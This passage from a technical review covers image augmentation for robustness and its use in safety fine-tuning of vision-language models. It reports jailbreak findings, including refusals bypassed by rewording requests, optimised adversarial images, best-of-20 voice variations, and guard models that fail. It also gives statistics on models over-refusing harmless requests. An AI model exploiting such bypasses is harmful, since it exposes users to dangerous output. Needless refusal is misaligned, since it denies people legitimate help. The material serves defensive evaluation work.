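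where f(c) is the average for many random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations, so a varied method can be close to many corruptions at once.

The researchers trained a classifier on each of the 512 combinations of nine common operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate (rank correlation above 0.6). The distance predicted error rates poorly for a few corruptions, including brightness changes.

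The formula uses the closest example because a few similar examples can be enough. When the team trained classifiers on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. This is encouraging for developers who can include only a small share of altered safety examples. It also suggests that the density rule overestimates learning time here.

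A method may score well on a standard benchmark partly because the alterations used in training resemble those in the test. To check this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new types of corruption and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. They set the severity so that an ordinary classifier made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowered the error rate compared with ordinary training.

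| Augmentation | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Artistic style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarially learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method helped less on the dissimilar corruptions, and noise in patches lost most of its benefit. The last two methods and the learned noise came from ready-made models with different training settings, so comparisons with the other rows are less exact. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new corruptions, which suggests that these were not simply harder.

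The averages in the table hide large differences between corruptions. AutoAugment and patch noise would have been almost no better than ordinary training if the new benchmark had left out two of its ten corruptions. On their own, the averages fit the usual view that augmentation consistently improves robustness to corruption, as described in the 2026 paper *Suppress and Diversify*.

One of the new corruptions adds a single wave to the picture, much like the perturbation tested in each cell of a Fourier heat map. Training with patch noise lowered the error on this corruption only from 79.0% to 76.7%, even though Gaussian noise contains every frequency. This is probably because random noise spreads its energy over thousands of waves, so it never adds a single strong wave to a training image. Training with weak noise at a frequency may therefore not protect a model from a strong disturbance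 at that frequency.

### AugMix

Variety is the main idea behind AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AugMix* (2019). It alters a picture in four steps:

1. Apply one to three random operations in a row, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of shades.
2. Repeat this from the original picture until there are three altered versions.
3. Average the three versions with random weights.
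4. Blend the average with the original in a random proportion.

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, but the blending limits this damage. The researchers left out noise, blur, contrast and other operations that overlap with the test corruptions. Some of the remaining operations still resemble those corruptions by Mintun and colleagues' measure.

AugMix also penalises a classifier for giving different answers to copies of the same picture. For each original, training creates two altered copies and minimises

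loss = L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

JS(p, p₁, p₂) = ⅓ [KL(p‖m) + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m)], with m = (p + p₁ + p₂)/3

L is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label y. The classifier's probabilities are p for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the copies. KL measures how far each set of probabilities is from their average, m, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which applied the same loss to other architectures, gives AugMix's λ as 12.

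Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 when given the original picture, 0.95 with one copy and 0.30 with the other. JS is then about 0.24, so the penalty is about 2.9, while the ordinary loss on the original is only 0.05. Nearly all the training signal comes from the disagreement. If all three probabilities were 0.30, the penalty would be zero, and only the ordinary loss would train the model to refuse.

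This kind of loss could suit safety training because it penalizes a model for refusing the clean version of a request but not an altered one. But it assumes that all versions of the request deserve the same answer. Overlaying shifted copies of an image could make small text illegible, and the penalty would then train the model to respond as if it could still read the harmful words, which could increase over-refusal.

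AugMix cut the average error rate of four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows error rates for one of the networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0 |
| Random chains and the consistency penalty | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains, no penalty | 13.1 |
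| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

Random variety alone accounts for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. None of these versions changed the range of frequencies affected while holding variety fixed, so the experiment did not test spectral breadth. A Fourier heat map showed that the finished classifier was much more robust at middle and high frequencies and remained robust at low ones, but varied training could produce that broad robustness without any deliberate attempt to cover the spectrum.

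### Fourier-basis augmentation

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, covered the spectrum deliberately by adding single waves to training pictures. For each colour channel c, their method computes

x′_c = clip(x_c + σ_c W_c)

W_c is a stripe pattern with a random frequency and direction, scaled as in a Fourier heat map. The strength σ_c is also random, usually small but occasionally large. Clipping keeps pixel values between black and white. Each picture contains only three waves, but training covers the spectrum over many pictures.

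The classifier trains on an ordinary copy and a wave-covered copy of each picture, with the two losses weighted equally. Using both copies roughly doubles the computation. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages from the training images, the researchers kept separate averages for the two kinds of copy.

On ImageNet-C, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 46.2%, with the largest improvements on noise. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose slightly, from 75.6% to 76.5%. On Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 47.6%, but two of those ten corruptions consist of added waves and so are no longer dissimilar to the training data, which makes this result weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

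The ordinary copies and separate averages matter. Without them, a smaller network's accuracy on ImageNet-C barely rose, from 32.9% to 33.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 68.9% to 66.7%. With both, it reached 35.9% on ImageNet-C and 68.2% on clean images. The comparison changes both at once, so it does not show which one helped. Transformers generally don't use batch normalisation, and a small transformer gained 8 points on ImageNet-C without separate averages.

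The team did not vary the frequency range, so their results show that varied waves help but not that the waves need to span the spectrum. They could have tested whether spectral breadth was responsible by comparing waves from the whole spectrum with equally many waves from only half of it.

### Amplitude-phase recombination

A developer can also change the strength of the waves already in a picture. A wave's strength is its amplitude, and its position is its phase, the φ in the formula for a row of pixels. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) argues that classifiers rely too heavily on amplitude, while people recognise objects mainly from phase. One of its examples combines the phases of a revolver picture with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle picture. People could still see a revolver, but the classifier identified a jigsaw puzzle.

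Their augmentation creates many pictures of this kind:

new picture = inverse Fourier transform of (Aⱼ · e^(iφᵢ))

This augmentation combines the phases φᵢ of one picture with the amplitudes Aⱼ of another and keeps the first picture's correct label. A second version combines phases and amplitudes from differently altered copies of the same picture. The two versions can also be used together.

On CIFAR-10-C, swapping amplitudes between different pictures cut the average error from 29.0% to 19.7%. Swapping between copies of the same picture cut it to 12.2%, and combining the two methods cut it to 10.0%. The 12.2% figure partly reflects the variety of the AugMix operations used to make the copies, so the 19.7% figure is a better indication of the effect of changing amplitude alone.

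The benefits on ImageNet-C were uneven. Swapping between pictures lowered a ResNet-50's errors on fog from 75% to 55% of those made by AlexNet, an older network used as the benchmark's reference. On zoom blur, the ratio rose from 80% to 81%. Training on noise with fog's spectrum, by contrast, had made Yin and colleagues' classifier worse on fog. A swap may be closer to what fog does, because it changes the strength of a picture's own waves without adding random ones.

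The method alters all frequencies at once, and the researchers did not try swapping amplitudes in one band at a time. The effect of spectral breadth remains untested here, as it does for AugMix and the added waves.

Vaish and colleagues also compared all three approaches. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean pictures | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
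| Ordinary | 75.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Amplitude-phase recombination | 71.9 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| Added waves | 76.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| AugMix and added waves | 75.6 | 50.6 | 51.8 |

Combining AugMix with added waves worked better than either alone, but the comparison favours the team's own method in some respects. The team trained for 90 epochs, while the original AugMix experiments ran for 180 and raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points instead of lowering it. Amplitude-phase recombination also lowered clean accuracy by only half a point in its original paper. AugMix may also need a large enough network, since it lowered the smaller ResNet-18's accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures in the same study.

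### Augmentation as spectral regularisation

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, explain mathematically how augmentation changes what a linear model learns. Suppose the altered copies of each example vary at random but average out to the original. With squared error and n training examples, the average loss on the altered copies is

loss on the originals + n · wᵀCw

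where w is the list of weights. C is the covariance of the alterations, a matrix that records how much they vary in each direction. Augmentation therefore acts as a penalty on weights that respond strongly to the alterations.

In the linear model of refusal described earlier, adding noise of variance sₖ to waves of variance vₖ moves the final weight at frequency k from 1 to vₖ/(vₖ + sₖ). With vₖ = 1/k² as before, three kinds of noise give these final weights:

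| Added noise | Weight at frequency 1 | Weight at frequency 4 | Weight at frequency 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of 0.01 at every frequency | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the picture's own variance at every frequency | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Variance of 0.01 at frequency 16 only | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

Noise spread equally across all frequencies makes the model ignore fine detail, almost as if the noise were confined to the highest frequency. Noise that follows the picture's spectrum reduces all the weights by the same proportion, so fine detail keeps its relative importance. The random waves in Fourier-basis augmentation fall between these cases because the method chooses each frequency equally often, but there are more distinct waves at high frequencies, so each high-frequency wave receives less energy on average.

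The theory also describes the effect as a change in the data. Training with augmentation gives the same predictions as ridge regression, which penalises all weights equally, on data with a different covariance:

new covariance = C^(−1/2) Σ C^(−1/2)

Σ is the original covariance. In the linear refusal model, this replaces the variance vₖ with the ratio vₖ/sₖ. White noise leaves the relative variances unchanged, while noise with the same spectrum as the picture makes them all equal.

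Lin and colleagues conclude that the equal penalty always helps, because it stops the model from fitting random errors in the training labels. The change in covariance helps if it suppresses irrelevant directions, but it introduces a systematic error if it suppresses directions that the correct answer depends on. This change does the most harm when a model must predict exact values and has more weights than training examples.

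Shrinkage harms classification less, since only the final decision counts. For instance, if training doubled every pixel value, a linear model would learn weights half as large, but a classifier would still make the same decisions on ordinary pictures. Refusing or complying is also a decision, so moderate shrinkage should do little harm unless the danger of a request lies only in fine detail.

Blur works differently from noise because blurred copies do not average out to the original. Suppose half the training pictures lose frequency 16 completely. In the linear model, the best weight for that frequency is still 1, because a missing wave adds nothing misleading to the score. Blur therefore doesn't reduce this model's reliance on fine detail as noise does. It can shift a model toward lower frequencies, but only if they carry the same information.

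The theory helps predict which frequencies an augmentation will suppress, but it does not explain which unfamiliar alterations a deep network will handle. A linear model trained with squared error responds only to the average and covariance of the alterations, so two kinds of noise that match in both should be interchangeable. Lin and colleagues' formulas give roughly equal variance at every pixel for ordinary random noise and for noise that replaces random pixels, provided the original pixels vary by similar amounts. Yet Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer between two such kinds of noise.

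### Latent denoising in multimodal models

The classifier methods alter pixels. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, instead altered the visual tokens that pass from the image encoder to the language model. They added random noise to about 10% of the tokens and replaced another 2% with a blank token. For a noisy token, the formula is

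z′ = (1 − τ)z + τε

Here z is the original token, ε is random noise, and τ is a random strength of up to 0.15. The method mostly adds noise to tokens from important parts of the picture and blanks out less important ones.

A small extra network halfway through the language model is trained to recover the encoder's clean features for the altered tokens. Training rewards both accurate recovery and good answers. After training, the developers remove the extra network and stop altering tokens, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

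The researchers tested the method by adding noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to pictures from 11 question-answering benchmarks. At the highest severity, the method raised the scores of both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on every benchmark under every family of corruption. Training had included none of these corruptions.

Part of this improvement comes from better performance on clean pictures, so the table shows how many points Qwen2.5-VL lost when the pictures were corrupted. GQA contains questions about objects and their positions, and TextVQA contains questions about text in pictures.

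| Benchmark and training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, ordinary | 12.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| GQA, latent denoising | 10.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| TextVQA, ordinary | 47.7 | 47.9 | 10.9 | 22.9 |
| TextVQA, latent denoising | 47.2 | 47.8 | 10.7 | 23.2 |

The method made answers about objects more robust but hardly changed how much performance dropped on text in images. The image encoder stayed fixed during training, which may explain the difference, since the language model cannot recover words the encoder has lost. A safety team could expect the same limit with harmful text in a blurred image.

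These results suggest that augmentation can help even when the training images don't look like the test images, whereas earlier work found that it helped mainly when they did. The results may still fit Mintun and colleagues' account, because they measured similarity between features rather than appearance. Fog and noise both change the visual tokens that the language model receives, so training on altered tokens may prepare it for either.

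The study did not compare latent denoising with pixel augmentation, though, so it doesn't show which works better. The recovery task also gave the language model extra training in representing pictures, which may account for some of the gain. Doubling the share of noisy tokens made the model worse on a range of ordinary benchmarks.

### Comparing the options

The table brings together these results and the earlier classifier experiments. Costs are changes in accuracy on clean pictures.

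| Augmentation | What it covers | Cost on clean pictures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Similar noise and some blur, but it can make fog and low contrast harder | About 2 points on CIFAR-10; about half a point on ImageNet with noise in patches | Strong, including clear failures to transfer |
| Blur | Very similar blurs | About 3 points on CIFAR-10 when every training picture lost its high frequencies | Weak, with few direct tests of transfer |
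| Single waves | Many benchmark corruptions, especially noise | From a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 1 | Moderate: several networks, but one team |
| Amplitude swaps | Noise, fog and contrast, but not zoom blur | Half a point to 4 points | Moderate: two teams with different results |
| Mixed operations (AugMix) | Most benchmark corruptions and some dissimilar ones | From a loss of 4 points to a gain of 1.5 | Strong for classifiers |
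| Learned alterations (DeepAugment) | The widest range of any single method that Mintun and colleagues tested | About 2.4 points | Moderate, because training settings differed |
| Noise in visual tokens | Four families of corruption, with little extra help for reading | Usually a small gain | Promising: one study, but on multimodal models |

For safety data, mixed operations are probably the best starting point, as long as someone checks that the harmful detail remains recognisable. The team can then add a few examples of the alterations it most expects, such as heavy compression or poor lighting, since even rare examples can help with similar inputs. Single waves are an easy addition if a band test has found weaknesses at particular frequencies. Noise alone is a poor choice because it may teach the model to ignore the detail that makes a request harmful.

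## Building the safety data and checking that it worked

Before a team adds altered images to its safety data, it should measure where its own model fails. It should then alter harmful and harmless examples in the same proportions, so that the model does not learn to refuse whenever a picture looks damaged. The evidence that such images help is encouraging but thin. In the most relevant experiment, three vision-language models produced less toxic text in response to noisy images after safety training that included noise. But the comparison models differed in their training examples as well as in the noise, and the researchers measured toxic language, not refusal.

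### Robust-VLGuard

The experiment builds on VLGuard, a safety dataset of unaltered images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built its training set from 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response that explains the harm. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, one safe and one harmful, so a model can't tell from the image alone whether to refuse. After training on VLGuard and 5,000 general examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 0.9% of the harmful instructions about harmless images, down from 87.5%.

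In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) built Robust-VLGuard from 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard, and the other half are written instructions from an earlier text dataset. The team paired 500 of these instructions with random, unrelated photographs and left the other 500 without a picture. The general examples include questions about everyday scenes, charts, arithmetic and spatial layout. The team used GPT-4V to write fuller answers for them, because training on very short answers made the models less capable.

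During training, each image had a 70% chance of receiving Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise varied at random between 0.01 and 0.15, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The team trained only the image encoder, using LoRA, except in MiniGPT-4, where it also trained the layer connecting the encoder to the language model. Three epochs took about three hours on one GPU.

Training the encoder makes sense if the language model can already refuse and the noise only makes the encoder's features unlike those it was trained on. But examples without images give an image encoder no training signal, so the 500 text-only examples had no effect on the models in which only the encoder was trained, unless the software attached a placeholder image.

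To measure safety, the team used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of prompts that tend to draw toxic language. An attack counted as successful if an automatic classifier scored the reply above 0.5 for any kind of toxicity. A polite reply with dangerous instructions could therefore count as safe, so the attack success rates are only indirect evidence about refusal.

### Calculating the coverage gaps

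The table gives attack success in per cent, with gains and gaps in percentage points. The noisy test images had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model and safety data | Clean images | Noisy images | Gain, clean | Gain, noisy | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, original | 50.5 | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| InternVL2-8B, VLGuard | 27.7 | 39.9 | 22.8 | 17.3 | 5.5 |
| InternVL2-8B, Robust-VLGuard | 29.9 | 34.5 | 20.6 | 22.7 | −2.1 |
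| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, original | 57.7 | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, VLGuard | 50.3 | 52.3 | 7.4 | 7.8 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Robust-VLGuard | 43.6 | 42.3 | 14.1 | 17.8 | −3.7 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, original | 34.8 | 44.1 | – | – | – |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, VLGuard | 41.3 | 43.7 | −6.5 | 0.4 | −6.9 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, Robust-VLGuard | 16.0 | 16.5 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 |

The result that would worry a safety team appears only with InternVL2, which ordinary safety training helped less with noisy images than with clean ones. Training with noise removed the difference. Ordinary training helped LLaVA about equally with both. It made MiniGPT-4 more toxic with clean images, which is the only reason that model's gap of −6.9 after ordinary training looks good.

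The InternVL2 gap is also uncertain. If the four rates came from independent samples of 1,200 replies each, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the team reused the same prompts and averaged three runs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the two training sets differ in other ways. The VLGuard versions were trained on 3,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones, with the original short answers. The toxicity test pairs harmful requests with unrelated pictures. Robust-VLGuard has 500 examples of this kind, but the VLGuard versions were trained on none. LLaVA's gain on clean images was also nearly twice as large with Robust-VLGuard as with VLGuard, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered, although noise can improve results on clean images too.

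A fairer test would be to train the same model on Robust-VLGuard twice, once with noise and once without. Wang and colleagues instead varied the share of safety examples and the number of epochs. They chose two general examples for every safety example, because more safety data made the model less helpful.

The experiment also can't show which frequency band matters, because Gaussian noise covers all of them. The test noise fell within the range used in training, so the result shows only that the models learned to handle this kind of noise. Some of the classifiers described earlier learned to handle one kind of noise but failed on another that looked almost the same.

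### How filling one gap can open another

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) studies a different gap in safety training and includes the controls that the noise experiment lacks. Five models were given the same harmful questions about pictures in two versions. One asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to mark the answer on the picture with a point or a box, which a robot or software agent could then act on. Refusal rates averaged 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marks than for words, depending on the type of harm.

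The team then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on different versions of its safety data. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The harmless requests come from MOSSBench, a set of requests that only look dangerous.

| Safety training | Harmful, answer in words | Harmful, answer as a box | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Words only | 86.5 | 1.8 | 27.3 |
| Boxes only | 95.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 |
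| Both | 92.9 | 96.5 | 24.7 |

Safety training on words alone raised refusals by 8.5 points for words but lowered them by 7.9 for boxes, leaving the model less safe with boxes than before and creating a coverage gap of 16.4 points. The training data still contained ordinary box-drawing tasks, all of which called for a box, so the model may have learned to draw one whenever asked.

The equivalent mistake with images would be to add noise to the general examples but not to the harmful ones. Noise would then appear only with helpful answers. Refusal should transfer more easily between a clean picture and a blurred copy than between a sentence and a box, because the two pictures have far more in common, but the risk is still worth avoiding.

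Training on boxes alone fixed the model's responses to both kinds of harmful request but made it refuse more than half of the harmless ones. Training on both boxes and ordinary examples lowered that refusal rate to 24.7%. A team that adds altered examples to fill a gap should therefore keep the ordinary ones.

### Designing the data

The first step is to check whether the model's safety training has a gap, because models differ greatly in how they respond to noise. When Wang and colleagues tested four newer models with strong noise, toxic replies rose by 12.1 points on Ivy-VLM-3B but by only 3.1 on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. A team working with the Llama model would gain little from adding noisy images to its safety data. The band test described earlier can show which alterations leave a model unsafe, and the team can then add only images with those alterations.

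Harmful and harmless examples need the same alterations at the same strengths, because models readily learn shortcuts from unbalanced safety data. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found such a shortcut in VLGuard, where more than 80% of safe instructions begin with "what" and only harmful ones begin with "share". A version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard gave a harmful answer to 0.2% of harmful requests as originally worded. When the researchers tried three rewordings that began with "what", at least one drew a harmful answer for 55.0% of requests. Rewording harmless requests to begin with "share" raised refusals from 4.5% to 91.8%.

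Noise could become the same kind of shortcut if it appeared mostly in harmful examples. *DUAL-Bench* suggests that training on noisy data may also explain GPT-4.1's extra refusals on noisy backgrounds.

Chen and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with machine unlearning, which makes the model's internal response to harmful requests useless instead of teaching it to refuse. In the better of their two versions, the same rewordings raised harmful answers only to 10.2% and refusals of harmless requests only to 7.6%. But the unlearned model usually answered harmful requests with irrelevant text. It explicitly refused 4.8% of them, so a user would often get no explanation.

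Adding general examples to the safety data reduces over-refusal. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard alone, the share of harmless XSTest questions that it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Adding 5,000 general examples raised it to 80.8%, and text-only examples worked about as well as examples with pictures.

Each response also has to fit the altered picture. If blur makes a harmful label unreadable, the team should use a milder blur or write a response to what remains visible.

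Finally, the team should keep whole families of alterations out of training and test on them. *VLM-RobustBench* groups alterations into noise, blur, weather, digital damage, geometric distortion and changes of colour. Holding out a single type of blur would be too easy a test if the training data contained other blurs. Once the team revises its data in response to results on one family, that family no longer counts as held out, so it makes sense to save another for the final check.

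Two studies tested whether safety training extends to types of harm left out of the training data. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a small training set, and the trained model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. Shayegani and colleagues held out questions about dangerous actions by robots. Box refusals on these questions rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, compared with 96.5% for a type of harm that was in the training data.

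### A small data budget

Suppose a band test gives the same invented results as the earlier example. With noise in the middle band, the model gives harmful answers to 26% of harmful requests. With noise in the high band, it is safe but refuses 34% of harmless requests. The team is limited to 6,000 training examples and might divide them as follows.

| Type of example | Unaltered | Middle-band noise | High-band noise | Total |
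|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with safe responses | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, with answers | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| General tasks | 2,800 | 800 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 4,200 | 1,200 | 600 | 6,000 |

These numbers are illustrative and untested. The important feature is that one-sixth of the examples in every column are harmful, so the model can't use the noise to predict whether it should refuse. If the team altered only 300 harmful examples, every noisy picture in the data would be paired with a refusal. The model could then get all the noisy examples right by refusing whenever it saw noise.

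The high-band column includes harmful requests even though the model already handles them safely. Without them, training could reduce the over-refusal by teaching the model to comply whenever the input contains fine-grained noise.

Software can add the noise during training, so no one has to write extra examples. If it alters a new random 30% of the pictures in each epoch, then over three epochs about 66% of the examples will appear altered at least once and 97% will appear unaltered at least once. With Robust-VLGuard's 70%, these figures swap, so about a third of the examples never appear unaltered.

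A team can start with three hundred noisy harmful requests and add more if the gap remains, because small amounts of safety data can have a large effect. Zong and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A small number made the model much safer against plain harmful requests, while resistance to a simple jailbreak kept improving as they added more.

The team should also train a second model on the same 6,000 examples without noise. Comparing the two models would show what the noise contributed, which the published comparison of VLGuard and Robust-VLGuard can't show.

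### Checks before accepting the new model

It helps to set limits before training, when nobody has a disappointing result to explain away. A team might, for instance, require that:

- attack success with each held-out family of alterations is at most 5 points higher than with clean inputs;
- refusals of harmless requests rise by at most 3 points under any alteration;
- scores on general tasks fall by at most 2 points.

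The InternVL2 results show why one limit is not enough. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, the model's attack success rate was 12.2 points higher on noisy images than on clean ones, and its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 59.9 to 42.9. After fine-tuning on Robust-VLGuard, the gap was 4.6 points and the MM-Vet score fell from 59.9 to 56.2. The Robust-VLGuard model would meet the first limit if noise counted as a held-out family, but it would fail the third.

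#### Over-refusal

The harmless requests should come from a different source than the training data. Shayegani and colleagues found that their models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests in tests built like their training data, but on MOSSBench the refusal rate for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. They also cite a study in which VLGuard training raised a related model's MOSSBench refusal rate from 21.0% to 95.0%.

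Most of the requests should sound harmful, but a small set of neutral instructions is also useful. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on neutral instructions from 1% to 14%, although other models' rates hardly changed.

#### General ability

The team should test the model's ability on altered pictures as well as clean ones. The team could follow Parikh and colleagues, who tested each family of corruption at two severities and compared both the scores and the losses. Under severe noise, the ordinary LLaVA model's score on questions about objects fell from 61.9 to 57.4, while the score of the model trained with altered visual tokens fell from 63.5 to 60.4.

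At least one benchmark should require the model to read small text, because a test about large objects could miss a loss of fine detail.

#### Searching for the worst case

Average performance under random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. Wang and colleagues tested their noise-trained models with images optimised to draw toxic replies. The optimisation changed each pixel by at most 32 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

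| Noise-trained model | Clean image | Random noise | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9 | 34.5 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 |

MiniGPT-4 looks almost immune to noise in the middle columns, yet more than half of the optimised attacks succeeded.

Testers without access to a model's internals can alter a request in many ways and record whether any version works. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models this way with 100 harmful spoken requests. Plain requests drew a harmful answer 7.1% of the time. With 20 versions of each request, varying in accent, emotion, language and speaking rate, at least one succeeded 45.8% of the time.

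This kind of test needs a control in which the tester sends the unaltered input the same number of times. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 46% of the time, even if the alterations made no difference.

### Cleaning the image first

Developers can also try to remove alterations from the input instead of training a model on more of them. DiffPure-VLM, which Wang and colleagues introduced with their dataset, does this with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into pictures in small steps. The system resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels, adds a little noise, and uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The remaining error looks more like Gaussian noise than like the original attack, so a model trained on noisy images should be able to handle it.

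Cleaning alone was not enough to protect MiniGPT-4. It lowered the attack success rates of optimised images at three strengths from 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2% to about 45%, close to the rate for random noise but above the 34.8% for clean images. In the noise-trained version, cleaning lowered attack success from 53.7% to 13.6%, slightly below the rate for clean images. For the noise-trained InternVL2, it lowered attack success from 70.6% to 33.4%. Stronger attacks needed more cleaning. At twice the pixel limit, attack success on InternVL2 was 40.9% after 50 diffusion steps of cleaning and 35.7% after 100.

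Whether cleaning needs a noise-trained model is less clear. On LLaVA, cleaning lowered attack success from 70.4% to 51.1% after VLGuard training and from 62.5% to 43.9% after Robust-VLGuard training. The reductions are almost equal, so cleaning and noise training seem to have helped independently. MiniGPT-4 benefited much more from the combination.

Cleaning removes fine detail. An image 256 pixels wide can't hold more than 128 cycles across its width, so shrinking a 1,024-pixel-wide screenshot to that size removes the top three-quarters of its frequency range, along with any small print. The researchers acknowledge that resizing can introduce artefacts. Cleaning also can't reliably recover what blur has removed, because the diffusion model can only fill in plausible detail. The attack images appear to have been optimised without the cleaning step, and earlier defences that filtered images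 failed once attackers took the filter into account.

### Carrying refusal over from text

Safety examples with pictures are harder to collect than text-only ones, but ordinary fine-tuning on text is not enough to replace them. After Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on text-only safety data, it stopped complying with harmful instructions that came without a picture, but it still complied with 85.1% of the harmful instructions about harmless pictures.

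D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, got better results by changing the model's internal state as it runs. As in the *MMALIGNER* experiments, they used a direction d that points towards refusal, here the average state for harmful text prompts that the model refused minus the average for harmless ones that it answered. For a new input with state h, the method amounts to

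h′ = h + r·d if ⟨h − μ, d⟩ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

The vector d has length 1, and μ is the average state for randomly coloured images with no content. Subtracting μ removes the effect of the mere presence of an image. The size of the push, r, is the distance from h − μ to the nearer of the two text averages, adjusted in the same way. The push therefore applies only to inputs that already lean towards refusal.

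The researchers asked five models to caption harmful and harmless pictures, and the table shows the results. The first two columns give refusal rates in per cent. MMMU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning with pictures.

| Model | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
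| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |

The method needs no training and no harmful pictures, and it also raised Qwen3-VL's refusals on a video benchmark from 28.8% to 88.2%. However, it cut Qwen3.5's MMMU score by a quarter, and it depends on subtracting μ. Without that step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless pictures. The captioning task probably understates over-refusal because it did not include harmless requests that sound harmful.

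The main experiments did not use distorted images. Noise might shift a model's internal state towards or away from refusal, much as adding a picture does. A developer could test for this by adding noise to the coloured images and measuring how far μ moves along d. If the shift were similar for all pictures, subtracting it might close a gap without any new safety data, though this idea is untested.

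### The price of audio defences

Feng and colleagues also compared two defences that need no change to an audio model's weights: a separate guard model, VoiceShield, that screens each recording, and a system prompt that tells the model to be careful. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten models, and its first column covers plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack.

| Defence | Harmful answers, average | Harmful answers, best of 20 voices | Harmless requests refused |
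|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 45.8 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 16.5 | 44.1 | 30.7 |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4 | 9.8 | 46.1 |

The guard also has a coverage gap. It cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts spoken outright from 17.6% to 0.4%, but it did almost nothing against attacks that searched over accents and speaking styles.

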